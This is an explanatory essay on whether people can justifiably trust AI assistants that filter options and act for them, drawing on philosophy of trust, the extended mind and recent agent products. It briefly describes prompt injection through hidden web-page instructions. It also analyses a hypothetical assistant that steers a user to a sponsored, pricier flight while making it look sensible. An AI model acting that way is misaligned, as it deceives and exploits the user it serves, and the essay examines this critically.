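# When a person can reasonably trust an AI assistant to think and act for them

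## What an AI assistant does for a person, and who controls it

An AI assistant is a computer system that processes information for a person and often acts for them too. It runs on a large language model, a program that a company first trains on enormous amounts of text until it can continue any passage it receives, and then trains further to follow instructions. The first popular assistants of this type only returned text, and the person did the rest alone. Many assistants can now use a browser, a mailbox or a payment card, and people give them whole tasks, such as sorting mail or buying a ticket. Companies tend to sell these more active assistants as "agents". *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, distinguishes a chatbot, which returns text and waits for the next message, from an agent, which receives a goal and selects the actions that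 lead to it.

People relied on brokers and secretaries long before computers. But unlike with a human helper, several companies, and sometimes strangers, shape what an AI assistant does, and the person it works for sees very few of them. This difference matters a good deal for trust.

### Four kinds of help

A traveller is away for work, and her daughter has a recital at six on Saturday evening. This example is adapted from *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, a paper by Cheong, Hua and colleagues on whether AI systems can fill the legal role of human agents. The traveller could use an assistant in four ways, each leaving her less of the decision than the one before.

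She could ask a question, such as when the last direct flight lands, and make the whole decision herself using the answer, which she can usually look up elsewhere. She could ask to see the sensible flights, and the assistant would filter and summarise them before she chose from what was left. She could ask which flight to take and be free to ignore the recommendation. Or she could type "book me a flight home that arrives before Saturday's recital" and let the assistant choose and pay. Only this last request is delegation, because it hands over the choice itself, while in the other cases the assistant just informs her choice.

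This order follows how much of the deciding she gives up, which may not match how much she risks. Someone who asks an assistant whether two medicines are safe together still makes the decision herself, but she risks far more than someone who lets it reorder printer paper and could lose a few dollars.

An assistant starts to steer the outcome as soon as it filters the options, even before it spends any money. Suppose thirty flights would get a traveller home in time and the assistant lists three, the cheapest at $310. She compares the three carefully and takes that one, but the assistant had left out a direct flight at $240. However careful she is, she can only choose the best of the three, and she cannot tell whether the filter cost her $70 or nothing. An omission is harder to catch than a false statement. She can check a wrong arrival time against the airline's timetable, but to discover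 a missing flight she would have to repeat the search she wanted to avoid.

Filtering can still help, since few people compare thirty flights well, and newspaper editors and search engines filter too. But people using a search engine can click through to the remaining results, while an assistant may return only two sentences and a price. Genasci Smith and colleagues also worry that consumers may never see the options an agent passed over. They conclude that telling people about a company's conflicts of interest is useful but won't solve the problem.

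With older software, as Cheong and colleagues point out, the user specified an operation and the program executed it, as when a spreadsheet recalculated its cells or a search engine returned documents. Under full delegation, the user specifies the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, including actions that affect other people. An assistant that sends an email, places a hold on a seat or moves a dentist's appointment leads someone else to expect something, and the user may have to answer for it.

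### One request, step by step

What happens between the traveller's sentence and the ticket? The details vary from product to product, but the general course is much the same.

Before the model processes the traveller's request, the application (the program or website where she typed it) adds other text. This usually starts with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company offering the assistant and is normally hidden from the user. A travel application's system prompt might tell the model to keep replies short, quote prices in dollars and list certain airlines first. The application may then add stored memories, which are notes from earlier conversations, such as her home airport, her dislike of early departures and what she paid last time. It also adds descriptions of the tools the model may use. The model receives all of this, with her request, as one long text.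 The application's maker has therefore shaped this text through the system prompt and the rules for what to store and when to retrieve it, and the traveller has shaped it partly through remarks she made months ago and has forgotten.

The model then has to interpret her request. Her sentence leaves out when the recital starts, how long the drive from the airport takes and how much she is willing to pay to be safe. The model might look in her calendar, ask her, or guess. Which of these it tends to do depends largely on its training, so the trainer, the company that built the model, has the most influence here, although a system prompt can change the tendency. The host, the company whose servers run the model, also has influence because it decides which version runs, which filters apply and how much computing power a request gets. Cheong and colleagues mention that a provider could favour itself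 by secretly slowing the service for customers who pay less, but they give no measured case of this.

A language model can't look up today's fares on its own, so it needs a tool. It writes a short structured request with the two airports and the date, and the application passes this to an outside program, such as a fare database, which returns the results as text for the model to process. Many applications connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. The tool's supplier controls which airlines the results include, in what order, and with which fees. If the database omits a flight, even a very capable assistant will miss it unless it also searches somewhere else.

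Commercial agreements set many of these limits. *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Google's conversational search could complete hotel bookings through ten partner companies, so people can use it to book only through companies that Google has partnered with. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) described a booking agent whose maker is itself a travel marketplace. Sellers can also shut assistants out. On November 11, 2026, United Airlines said it was banning AI agents from making reservations for travellers, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. Slashdot's summary of the CBS report, *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026), said the ban covers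 "unauthorized third-party" agents and extends to check-in and account changes. This seems to allow agents that United approves. An unapproved assistant might still find a United flight, but the traveller would have to book it herself.

The assistant may also open web pages, such as the airline's baggage rules or the school's page with the time of the recital. The text of each page is added to the same long text that already holds the system prompt and the request, which gives whoever wrote the page some influence over the assistant. Cheong and colleagues explain that the model can't verify who its legitimate user is and processes all its input in the same way. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a page in the hope that the model will follow them, which security researchers call prompt injection. Providers train their models to give some sources of instructions priority over others,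 but the attacks still sometimes succeed against products in public use. Even without an attacker, an honest and capable assistant will get the traveller home too late if the school's page still shows last year's starting time.

The model then compares the flights it has found. Suppose a direct flight lands at 2:00 p.m. and costs $420, while a flight with one change lands at 4:40 p.m. and costs $260. Which is better depends on how much the traveller would mind missing the recital, which the model has to estimate from one sentence and a few stored notes. Habits from its training, the order of airlines in the system prompt and gaps in the database all affect the comparison too. The traveller sees a single proposal, and if it is a poor one, she can't tell from it which of these influences was responsible.

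The system's design determines whether she sees a proposal before the money is spent. Some systems pause for approval before each action, and others run through the whole task unsupervised. Genasci Smith and colleagues stress that it matters whether the developer, the company that deploys the agent, or the user makes that choice.

In November 2026, four companies demonstrated a careful way to let an AI agent make a purchase. In a live transaction, the agent searched for a flight, booked it, paid and obtained the ticket, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). Booked AI supplied the agent, and the flight offers came through Travelport, which links travel sellers to airlines. The user looked at the flight and fare in a chat and approved that exact booking and amount. Basis Theory kept the card details in a secure vault, so the agent never had the card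 number. Mastercard's system tied the approval to the transaction, so a purchase that differed from what the user had approved would not go through, and any later purchase would need new consent.

This protects the user if the assistant buys the wrong thing. It doesn't help if the assistant's proposal was wrong, because she approved the booking based on what the assistant showed her.

### How much of this the user controls

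That one ticket involved Booked AI, Travelport, Basis Theory, Mastercard and an airline, plus whoever trained and hosted the underlying model. In other cases, a single company fills several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains its own models and also makes ChatGPT, the application that people type into, so its interests can affect several steps of the same request.

Cheong and colleagues argue that control over an assistant is spread across the trained model, system prompts, tools, safety filters and surrounding software, and that the user can neither observe nor change any of these. They contrast this with human agents, for whom the law of agency assumes one agent acting for one person, the principal. An outsider can bribe or flatter a human travel agent but can't directly alter how the agent thinks. A model's trainer, however, builds the process that makes the choices, and the application's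 maker adds instructions to it with every request.

The contrast is sound, but the claim about the user is slightly overstated, because people choose which application to use and which accounts to connect to it. Some products offer more control. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, the launch page for a line of personal agents, has sections on access and permissions and on the review and approval of actions. But these controls mostly govern what an assistant may access or do. A traveller can deny the assistant access to her mailbox or insist on approving every payment, but neither control shows her how it ranked the flights.

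### What assistants can do in late 2026, and who uses them

The personal agents on that page, which OpenAI calls dots, became available in September 2026 and were to reach only some paying customers at first. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 applications, keeps working after the user closes the chat, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that OpenAI lists travel arrangements among their uses. Similar products are easy to find. Genasci Smith and colleagues count seven large companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, that have built agents into browsers and apps since early 2025. The technology is therefore well able to handle the flight request. However, the four-company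 purchase was a demonstration with no date for a public launch, and United's ban came one day before that demonstration was announced. A lack of permission from sellers may limit the traveller's assistant more than any lack of ability.

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). OpenAI's products for longer work are ChatGPT Work, which carries out jobs across a person's apps and files, and Codex, which writes software. Together they had over 35 million weekly users, about 3% of ChatGPT's total, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The comparison is rough, since people may use ChatGPT itself for some of the same jobs, but it suggests that most people still come for answers, summaries and advice. If so, the hidden drawback of filtering already affects many more people than the risk of a wrong purchase does.

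People also seem to give an assistant more to do the longer they use it. Six months after signing up, users of ChatGPT's individual plans sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The company used a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026 and sorted messages into 53 categories. The increase in kinds of task is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI counted every kind a person had ever tried, and that total can only go up. The number of daily messages could have fallen. Its rise could mean that people found the assistant reliable or just that they got used to it, and it is hard to tell which from a count of messages.

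A traveller asking an AI assistant to find a flight needs to distinguish three questions before she types her request. The first is whether the assistant is good enough at this job that she would do no better herself. The second is whether it acts in her interest, when an airline, a booking site or the assistant's own provider might gain from a different ticket. The third is how she could know either of these things when she sees only one flight and a price.

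## Trust, reliance and confidence in institutions

People say they trust their alarm clock, their doctor and their bank, but they mean something different each time. Philosophers tend to reserve the word "trust" for dealings between people and use other words for the rest. The distinction matters because each attitude requires different evidence. A traveller who merely relies on her assistant needs to know how it has performed. If she trusts it, she also needs some idea of its goals.

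### Three ways to depend on someone

The philosopher Richard Holton defines relying on something as acting on the supposition that it will happen, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains. People can therefore rely on things they have doubts about. A traveller who knows that flights run late still relies on a 2:00 p.m. arrival when she promises her daughter to be at the recital. How sound her reliance is depends on how good the prediction behind it is. Past behaviour alone can support such a prediction, and it doesn't matter why a plane or a clock behaves as it does, so long as it continues to.

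Most philosophers think that trust is reliance plus something else. Annette Baier proposed in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that the extra element is the other person's good will. She gives the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because his routine had nothing to do with them. A friend who had promised to wake them and slept in would have let them down. Baier wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that later philosophers overlooked the second half of that phrase and came to treat every breach of trust as a betrayal. Baier's milder version is easier to believe, since a friend who forgets to water the plants has hardly betrayed anyone.

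Reliance can also continue after trust is gone. Baier points out that people with nowhere else to go will still buy food at the local shop after someone has poisoned food there. They no longer trust other shoppers, so they rely instead on those shoppers' fear of the new security guards.

Philosophers disagree about what separates trust from reliance. For Russell Hardin, a trustworthy person wants the relationship to continue and therefore treats the other's interests as part of her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes to daydream about them. He meets Hardin's definition, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Karen Jones at first held that a trustworthy person is favourably moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. She later stopped defining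 trust in terms of good will, because she found the narrow sense of "good will" too restrictive and the broad sense nearly meaningless.

In Katherine Hawley's view, people trust someone when they believe that the person has a commitment to do something and will do it, whatever the motive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a worker who always brings too much lunch. A colleague might come to rely on the leftovers, but the worker never committed to feeding anyone, so the colleague has no grounds for complaint when there are none.

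Confidence rests on outside rules and penalties. In *Trust and the Changing Terms of Social Solidarity* (2001), the sociologist Adam Seligman disputes Baier's remark that she trusts her plumber not to sabotage the pipes. The plumber knows that she can refuse to pay him, warn the neighbours or complain to the Better Business Bureau, so Seligman calls her attitude confidence in a system that will punish him if he cheats. Seligman would call it trust if she left her baby with the plumber while she rushed off to meet a colleague. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), a philosophical paper by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, uses "confidence" in much the same way, for cases in which people know little about the motives of those they deal with but know which rules bind them.

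A calculator is a simple case of reliance. If it gives a wrong answer, its owner may be annoyed and buy another, but resenting it would be silly.

Patients take all three attitudes toward a doctor. They rely on her to keep appointments. Seligman says that what people call trust in a doctor is really confidence in her abilities and in the system that gave her a degree. This seems right about her training but not about everything she does. Patients still have to trust her to spend ten more minutes on a puzzling symptom, or to advise against an unnecessary operation that would have paid her well, because the threat of a lawsuit may prevent gross negligence but won't make her do either of these things.

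Reliance, confidence and trust all fit an AI assistant poorly. If the traveller asks when the last flight lands, she can check the answer and, over time, build up a record to rely on. If the assistant ranks flights for her, she rarely learns whether it left out a better one, so she has little basis for predicting how well it will do next time. She can have confidence in part of the process, because a payment system like the one in the four-company demonstration can block a purchase she didn't approve. But no comparable rule guarantees a fair ranking, and Manzini and colleagues note that the AI field lacks the settled standards of older professions. That leaves trust, which many philosophers think is the wrong attitude to take towards a machine.

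### The argument that nobody can trust an AI

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, gives a full version of this argument. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Trusting someone takes more than predicting what they will do. The truster also counts on their good will, or on a commitment for which she can hold them responsible.
2. Good will requires feelings, and a commitment of this kind requires someone who can answer morally for what they do.
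3. An AI system has no feelings and cannot answer for its actions.
4. So nobody can trust an AI system. People can only rely on it, and anyone who believes otherwise has mistaken what kind of thing it is.

Philosophers call this kind of mistake a category error. Ryan was objecting to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had proposed that people should be able to trust the technology itself as well as its makers. *Keep Trusting* reports that one of the group's own members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Ryan grants that people can have confidence in an AI, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But he argues that it can't betray them and lacks the motives that trust requires. In his example, a robot chauffeur refuses to run a red light on the way to hospital. Its owner may be disappointed, but the robot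 hasn't betrayed him, because its program left it no choice.

Ryan has a practical worry as well. If people blame the machine when something goes wrong, the company that built it may escape responsibility.

Some philosophers reject the argument's first premise and treat trust as a judgement that the risk is low. On that view, trusting a machine is unproblematic, but so is trusting the daydreaming employer, and Ryan replies that the view describes only reliance. The second premise is weaker than it looks, because if Hawley is right, feelings are irrelevant and the question is whether an AI system can have commitments.

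Ryan supports the third premise by describing systems that follow their designers' criteria and rules, and he limits his case to AI built for specific tasks. This no longer describes the leading assistants, which get their tendencies from training and handle tasks that nobody listed in advance. But his central point doesn't depend on that description. A system that feels nothing cannot care about the person it works for, and the user cannot find out whether a language model feels anything. An assistant also cannot pay damages or lose a licence.

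### Replies, and what a user would do differently

The mildest reply is to accept the conclusion but hold that we trust the people or companies behind the AI. According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, talk of trusting an AI tool is a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. Ryan agrees at least that people who shop on eBay rely on its algorithms and trust the company. But the traveller's request passes through several companies, and it is hard for her to trust those she has never heard of. Hawley also doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups at all, as Bennett (2023) explains in *Trusting groups*. If Hawley was right, trust in the company is also just reliance.

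Manzini and colleagues concede that it may be a category error to trust an AI on the assumption that it has motives. But they argue that reliance, as philosophers define it, requires regular behaviour, and AI systems are often too opaque and too free in choosing their own steps to be regular. Uncertainty makes trust necessary between people, so the concept can apply to AI systems too.

This doesn't quite follow, since the weather is also uncertain and nobody trusts the weather. Baier's paper offers better support. She says that entrusting something to someone means leaving them some discretion in looking after it, within limits that people normally understand without having them spelled out. In her example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however good his intentions. Unlike the weather, an assistant with permission to choose and buy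 a flight has this kind of discretion.

A bolder reply is that an assistant doesn't need feelings, because it can have goals in a functional sense. A system has such a goal if it adjusts its actions to reach the same outcome. For example, if the 2:00 p.m. flight sells out, the assistant looks for another that lands before the recital. Simion and Kelp (2023) come close to this view in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, though they write about functions rather than goals. They argue that an AI is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that come with its functions. *Beyond the algorithm* explains that those functions come from what the AI's designers intended and from what it has a history of doing successfully.

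Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, are not convinced that a tool can have obligations. They hold that to trust something is already to treat it as a person. But a simpler objection matters more to users, who need to know whether an assistant's function serves them. A booking assistant designed to steer customers towards hotels that pay commission could fulfil its function perfectly without serving those customers.

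Suppose the traveller's assistant has made fifty bookings without trouble. Someone who accepts the category-error argument would tell her to treat this record as she would a car's, ignore the assistant's friendly tone and apologies, and take any complaint to the company. Those who think trust in an assistant is really trust in its makers would have her find out who built it and how they earn their money. Manzini and colleagues' point about uncertainty suggests limiting the assistant's discretion, such as by approving each purchase. A defender of functional goals would ask what the assistant was pursuing in those fifty bookings. If no airline had ever paid for better placement, the record can't show how the assistant will act when an airline does pay.

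The defender of mere reliance can accept that last point, because a record is a poor basis for predicting behavior in circumstances it never included. The two sides therefore disagree less in practice than their dispute over the word suggests. Even if the employer has treated his staff well for years, what he wants is the best guide to how he will treat them once circumstances change. The same is true of an assistant, whether or not "wants" is the right word for it.

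### Competence and alignment, in the assistant and its developer

Manzini and colleagues also make aims a condition of justified trust. They argue that a user trusts both the assistant and its developer, and that each must meet two conditions. The assistant must be competent, meaning able to do what it is supposed to do, and aligned with the user's values and interests. The developer must have the skill to build a competent assistant, and the skill, motives and commitment to build an aligned one. Trust is justified when the user's evidence gives her good reason to believe that these conditions are met. In 2024 they called their approach speculative because assistants that could reliably act for people across many areas did not yet exist, but the paid placement they worried about is possible with existing technology.

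An assistant can be aligned without being competent, or competent without being aligned, and the harm to the user depends on which condition fails. In the earlier flight search, the best option is a direct flight at $240. A competent and aligned assistant finds and offers it. An aligned but incompetent one looks for what suits the traveller but makes mistakes, such as missing the flight or taking last year's starting time from the school's page. These mistakes favour nobody in particular, and she will discover some of them without checking, for example when she arrives at an empty hall. She can then give the assistant easier work.

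A competent but misaligned assistant also finds the $240 flight, but shows her one at $310 because that airline pays the assistant's provider. Manzini and colleagues describe a user who sees her assistant as a friend who books her holidays, but it is designed to favour companies that have paid for access to her. Competence and misalignment are probably the most dangerous combination, because the $310 flight exists and gets her home on time, so the booking looks like another success. A more capable assistant would be better at making the choice seem sensible.

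If the assistant is neither competent nor aligned, it may push a sponsored flight that lands two hours after the recital begins. A user who knows the subject will notice and stop using it, so she may be safer with this assistant than with one that is competent but not aligned. A user who can't judge the result may pay too much and arrive late.

The line between incompetence and misalignment isn't always sharp. In one of the paper's examples, developers fine-tuned a medical assistant on Reddit posts by people with no medical training, so its advice sounds convincing but is unsafe. The paper classifies this as accidental misalignment, though it could equally be called incompetence.

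An assistant's trustworthiness may also differ from its developer's. A well-meaning company can accidentally build an assistant that pursues the wrong thing. A company that cares only about keeping subscribers may build one that serves them well, for as long as that keeps them subscribed.

How much evidence of alignment a user needs presumably depends on the task. When she asks an assistant what time a flight lands, she mostly needs it to be competent, because hardly anyone profits from giving her a wrong time. She needs more evidence of alignment when it helps her choose a flight, because many companies profit from which one she buys.

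### A trustworthy assistant and justified trust in it

An assistant is trustworthy if it is competent and aligned. A user's trust in it is justified if her evidence gives her good reason to think so, and either can be true without the other. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review of research on coding tools, describes someone who trusts a system to exactly the right degree by chance. Philosophers call such trust well-grounded, because the system deserves it, but unjustified. A traveller who picks an excellent assistant because she likes its icon is in this position. Another traveller's trust would be justified but not well-grounded if she read careful independent tests and chose the assistant that did best, not knowing that its provider had changed the ranking of flights the night before.

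Manzini and colleagues say that the assistant's actual trustworthiness is what ultimately matters, but that people can only go by the evidence they have. They call trust "justified" when good evidence makes it reasonable, even if withholding trust would also be reasonable, so a cautious person who declines to use a well-tested assistant has made no error.

The developer usually knows far more than the user about what the assistant optimises for and which tests it has passed. The developer can make the assistant more trustworthy without giving anyone outside the company a better reason to trust it.

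## Relying on an assistant without checking it

When an assistant proposes a flight, the traveller can check it or accept it unchecked. Most people act on what they remember, what their doctor tells them and what their calendar shows with very little checking, and few would call them careless. If that is reasonable, it may also be reasonable to accept an assistant's answers without checking them. Philosophers made much of the case for this before language models existed, and their best-known example is of a person who relies on a notebook.

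### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook in which he writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry plays the same role in his life that the memory plays in hers. Philosophers call this view the extended mind thesis.

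It rests on an idea that later writers named the parity principle. Clark and Chalmers argue that when something outside a person's head does a job that everyone would call thinking if it happened inside, it is part of that person's thinking. Their example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in the mind takes about a second, while choosing and pressing the rotation button takes about a third of that. Players therefore often press the button to see whether the shape will fit, and Clark and Chalmers count this as part of working out the answer.

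Few notebooks would qualify. Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

1. The notebook is always there, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

"The Extended Mind", by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that a notebook can hold some of the beliefs of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on it constantly. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether a person must have consciously endorsed information in the past for it to count as a belief, since people may acquire some beliefs without noticing. But they thought a guidebook that Otto opened once would be a much weaker case than his notebook, and that the internet would probably fail several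 of their criteria for most people.

Otto relies on his notebook without checking it, which seems quite reasonable, and the four conditions suggest why. That makes the example useful to a user even if she hasn't decided whether the notebook is really part of his mind.

### How an assistant with memory compares

An assistant with memory stores notes about the user, such as her home airport, and also produces new answers, such as a choice of flight. The notes are much more like Otto's notebook than the answers are.

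Anyone with a phone can easily meet the condition of constant availability. An occasional outage doesn't matter much, since Otto showers without his notebook and Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep. But the condition also covers how often a person uses the source. Someone who uses an assistant only to plan two trips a year doesn't depend on it the way Otto depends on his notebook.

Typing a question takes less effort than leafing through pages, but the traveller doesn't open the stored notes herself. *Memory in the Loop* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, distinguishes between having a quickly available store and consulting it. The software can either force a look-up or leave the decision to the model. A note that the traveller needs an hour to change planes is useless if the model plans her trip without retrieving it. Unlike Otto, who knows whether he has opened his notebook,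 the traveller may not know whether the assistant retrieved her note.

People can easily accept an assistant's output automatically when they shouldn't. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not automatically endorse what a language model produces, so someone who uses a model well is consulting it and has not extended her mind. The paper instead uses the term "AI extenders", which Hernández-Orallo and Vold introduced in 2019 for tools that add to a person's abilities without requiring automatic acceptance. It warns that the user's own ability may weaken, that she may become dependent on the tool, and that someone may manipulate her through it. Withholding automatic endorsement seems right for choosing a flight, but too strict for every task. If the traveller asks which of three dates she gave comes first, checking the answer is probably a waste of time.

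The notes and the answers differ most in whether the user could have endorsed them earlier. If she told the assistant to remember her home airport, she endorsed that note. She didn't endorse a note that she dislikes early departures if the application recorded it because she once turned one down. She may have done so only because she had a dentist's appointment that morning. She can't have already endorsed a new recommendation, because it didn't exist.

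Clark returned to the subject with two colleagues in *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025). They see a resemblance between the extended mind thesis and language models that look up outside documents before answering. They discuss Digital Andy, which draws on philosophical material without further training of the model, and ask whether the model and its outside resources form one extended system. Their comparison puts the machine in Otto's position, so it doesn't settle whether a person may use the machine as her notebook. New Scientist reports that Clark considers people's extension into generative AI neither good nor bad in itself, but worries that it leaves them vulnerable if a power cut or cyberattack takes the services away.

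### Why people stop questioning some sources

Accounts of trust based on good will or commitment don't fit a notebook well. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes another form of trust, which people can have in objects. A novice climber who hangs from a rope and keeps asking herself whether it will hold is relying on it with her life, but she doesn't yet trust it. An experienced climber no longer thinks about the rope, which leaves her free to think about the climb.

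On this account, to trust something to do a job is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. Nguyen breaks this attitude into a disposition to accept what the source provides straight away and a disposition to resist reopening the matter. Neither disposition is absolute. Someone who trusts a friend about films may catch him in one mistake about a cast list and still accept everything else he says about films. People can even doubt a source in general while trusting it in practice, like a researcher who studies the failures of human memory but never questions her own memory of what she had for breakfast.

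Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because they can hold only a little in mind at once. To follow a long line of reasoning, they have to use earlier conclusions whose evidence they have forgotten. The same applies to everyday tasks such as shopping from the list that he and his wife share in an online document. Whichever of them is in the shop buys everything on it. If he stopped at each item to wonder who had added it, and whether that person had looked in the fridge first, the list would be of little use.

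With the same attitude, Nguyen would buy the wrong things without hesitation if the software added or deleted an item. He says the efficiency and the vulnerability can't be separated, because both result from removing checks. People may be vulnerable even when they wrote the list themselves. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed out words they had to memorise. The researchers secretly added a word, and the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along.

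Technology that people use without questioning it can also change what they want. Nguyen's example is a fitness tracker, whose daily scores may change its wearer's reasons for exercising. Similarly, an assistant that always lists the cheapest flight first might lead the traveller to care more about price than she used to. Nguyen calls people technologically gullible if they adopt each new device without considering what it will change. He doesn't object to the unquestioning attitude itself, and compares it to an open border between two countries, which brings both freedom and risk.

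### Deferring to someone who knows more

A person's memory mostly records what she once knew, but she often relies on an assistant for things she has never known and couldn't easily work out. In those cases, relying on the assistant is more like relying on an expert than on her own memory.

Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational. If a patient has good reasons to believe that her doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, then she has good reasons to believe the diagnosis. She does not need to understand the doctor's reasons, and may lack the training to do so.

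Hardwig goes further and says it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who reads a little about her illness and overrules the doctor replaces a better judgement with a worse one. If she insisted on thinking for herself about everything, her beliefs would be crude and poorly tested. Experts have to rely on others too. He describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Collecting the data alone took about fifty physicists perhaps fifty person-years, and many of the authors would not even know how a given number in the paper was obtained.

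Philosophers disagree about whether the patient's reasons are evidence for the diagnosis. Hardwig holds that they are only evidence that the doctor knows what she is talking about. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that people depend on experts but denies that this leaves them without evidence. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, describes a way that believing on trust can produce knowledge. On any of these views, the patient still needs some reason to believe that this doctor is competent.

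An assistant may not qualify as an expert in Hardwig's sense, which is someone who has carried out a long and systematic inquiry. He adds that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. If an assistant reads an arrival time from the airline's timetable, the chain ends with the airline. But an assistant can also generate a baggage limit from patterns in its training without looking anything up. There may then be nobody in the chain who has the evidence, and the answer may look exactly the same to the traveller. The traveller can sometimes tell which happened by asking for the source and opening it.

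Hardwig also lists cases in which a layperson may refuse to defer to experts. She may be unable to identify them, or they may disagree. She may also have reason to think that an expert is lying or has an interest in the outcome. Hardwig observes that doubts about an expert's motives matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can catch a biased colleague by testing the argument itself. Similarly, a traveller looking at a single flight needs to know more about who profits from the recommendation when she is less able to judge it.

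### The case for unchecked reliance on an assistant

Neither Nguyen nor Hardwig was writing about AI assistants, but their ideas suggest an argument for relying on one without checking:

1. People have limited time and attention, so they must accept some sources without checking them.
2. Checking everything an assistant does would defeat the purpose of using it.
3. People already rely on their memories and on experts without checking, and this is reasonable.
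4. An AI assistant is like a memory or an expert in the respects that make this reasonable.
5. So it can be reasonable to rely on an AI assistant without checking it.

People do have limited time and attention, but that doesn't determine which sources they should trust without checking. A traveller who can't check everything could accept the airline's timetable and question what the assistant tells her. Her choice of what to check matters more when her attention is scarce.

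Checking everything would be pointless, since it would take her as long as doing the search herself, but she can check parts of the work. Comparing the arrival time with the start of the recital takes ten seconds and would catch the most painful mistake. She could also repeat one search in twenty, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how long it takes and how much harm the errors it would catch could do. On Nguyen's account, a person can be in a state between trust and distrust, in which she doesn't look for problems but is open to noticing them. A hiker on an ordinary path walks this way, and starts watching her feet when the ground gets bumpy.

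People have better grounds for relying on memory and experts than they usually notice. Memory gets corrected constantly, for example when someone looks for her keys where she remembers leaving them and they aren't there. A doctor has a degree and colleagues who may notice her mistakes. But unchecked reliance on memory can fail badly, as in the Waterloo experiment, so the fact that people rely on something without checking it doesn't make doing so reasonable, though their grounds for relying on it might.

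Everything then depends on whether an assistant is similar enough to a memory or an expert. There are three main reasons to doubt it.

### Differences from a notebook or a doctor

Otto wrote his notebook himself, whereas an assistant chooses what to write and how to word it. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) argue that this difference is large enough to need a new term, "midtended", for creative work that falls between what a person directs in her own mind and what she does with an outside aid. If the traveller asks an assistant to write an apology to her daughter's teacher, she may send a sentence she would never have thought of and be unsure afterwards how much of it she meant.

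Clark and Chalmers have a partial reply. They doubted that a person must have endorsed something in the past to believe it, and they allowed that other people could hold some of a person's beliefs. A waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold someone's beliefs about their favourite meals, and a secretary or an accountant might hold beliefs about other matters. Secretaries also select and compose information, as an AI assistant does. A person's own notes can be wrong too. In another of Clark and Chalmers's examples, Otto's twin has written 51st Street by mistake and walks to the wrong place.

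The reply shows that people can reasonably rely on words they didn't write. But it also makes it harder to justify relying on an assistant without checking it, because Clark and Chalmers say that extending a mind to another person takes a high degree of trust. Unlike Otto's notebook, a secretary who books his travel or the company behind an assistant could earn a commission by sending him to a different museum.

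The maker of an assistant can also change it overnight. A similar worry predates chatbots. *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* describes the philosopher Kim Sterelny's objection that Otto, who relies on a notebook for his memory, might drop it in a puddle, or an enemy might write false entries in it. Sterelny later softened some of these worries. Clark and Chalmers had pointed out that a surgeon could also tamper with the brain of Inga, who relies on her own memory, and that nobody denies she has beliefs just because this could happen.

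That answer works for rare events, but companies revise their software all the time. Nguyen makes this point about Google Search, whose components come from thousands of researchers and institutions and are constantly revised. If someone lets it guide her attention, part of her own thinking may change without her knowledge. She also can't judge the new version by the old one's record, just as a climber can't judge a replacement rope by the old rope's history, even if the two look the same.

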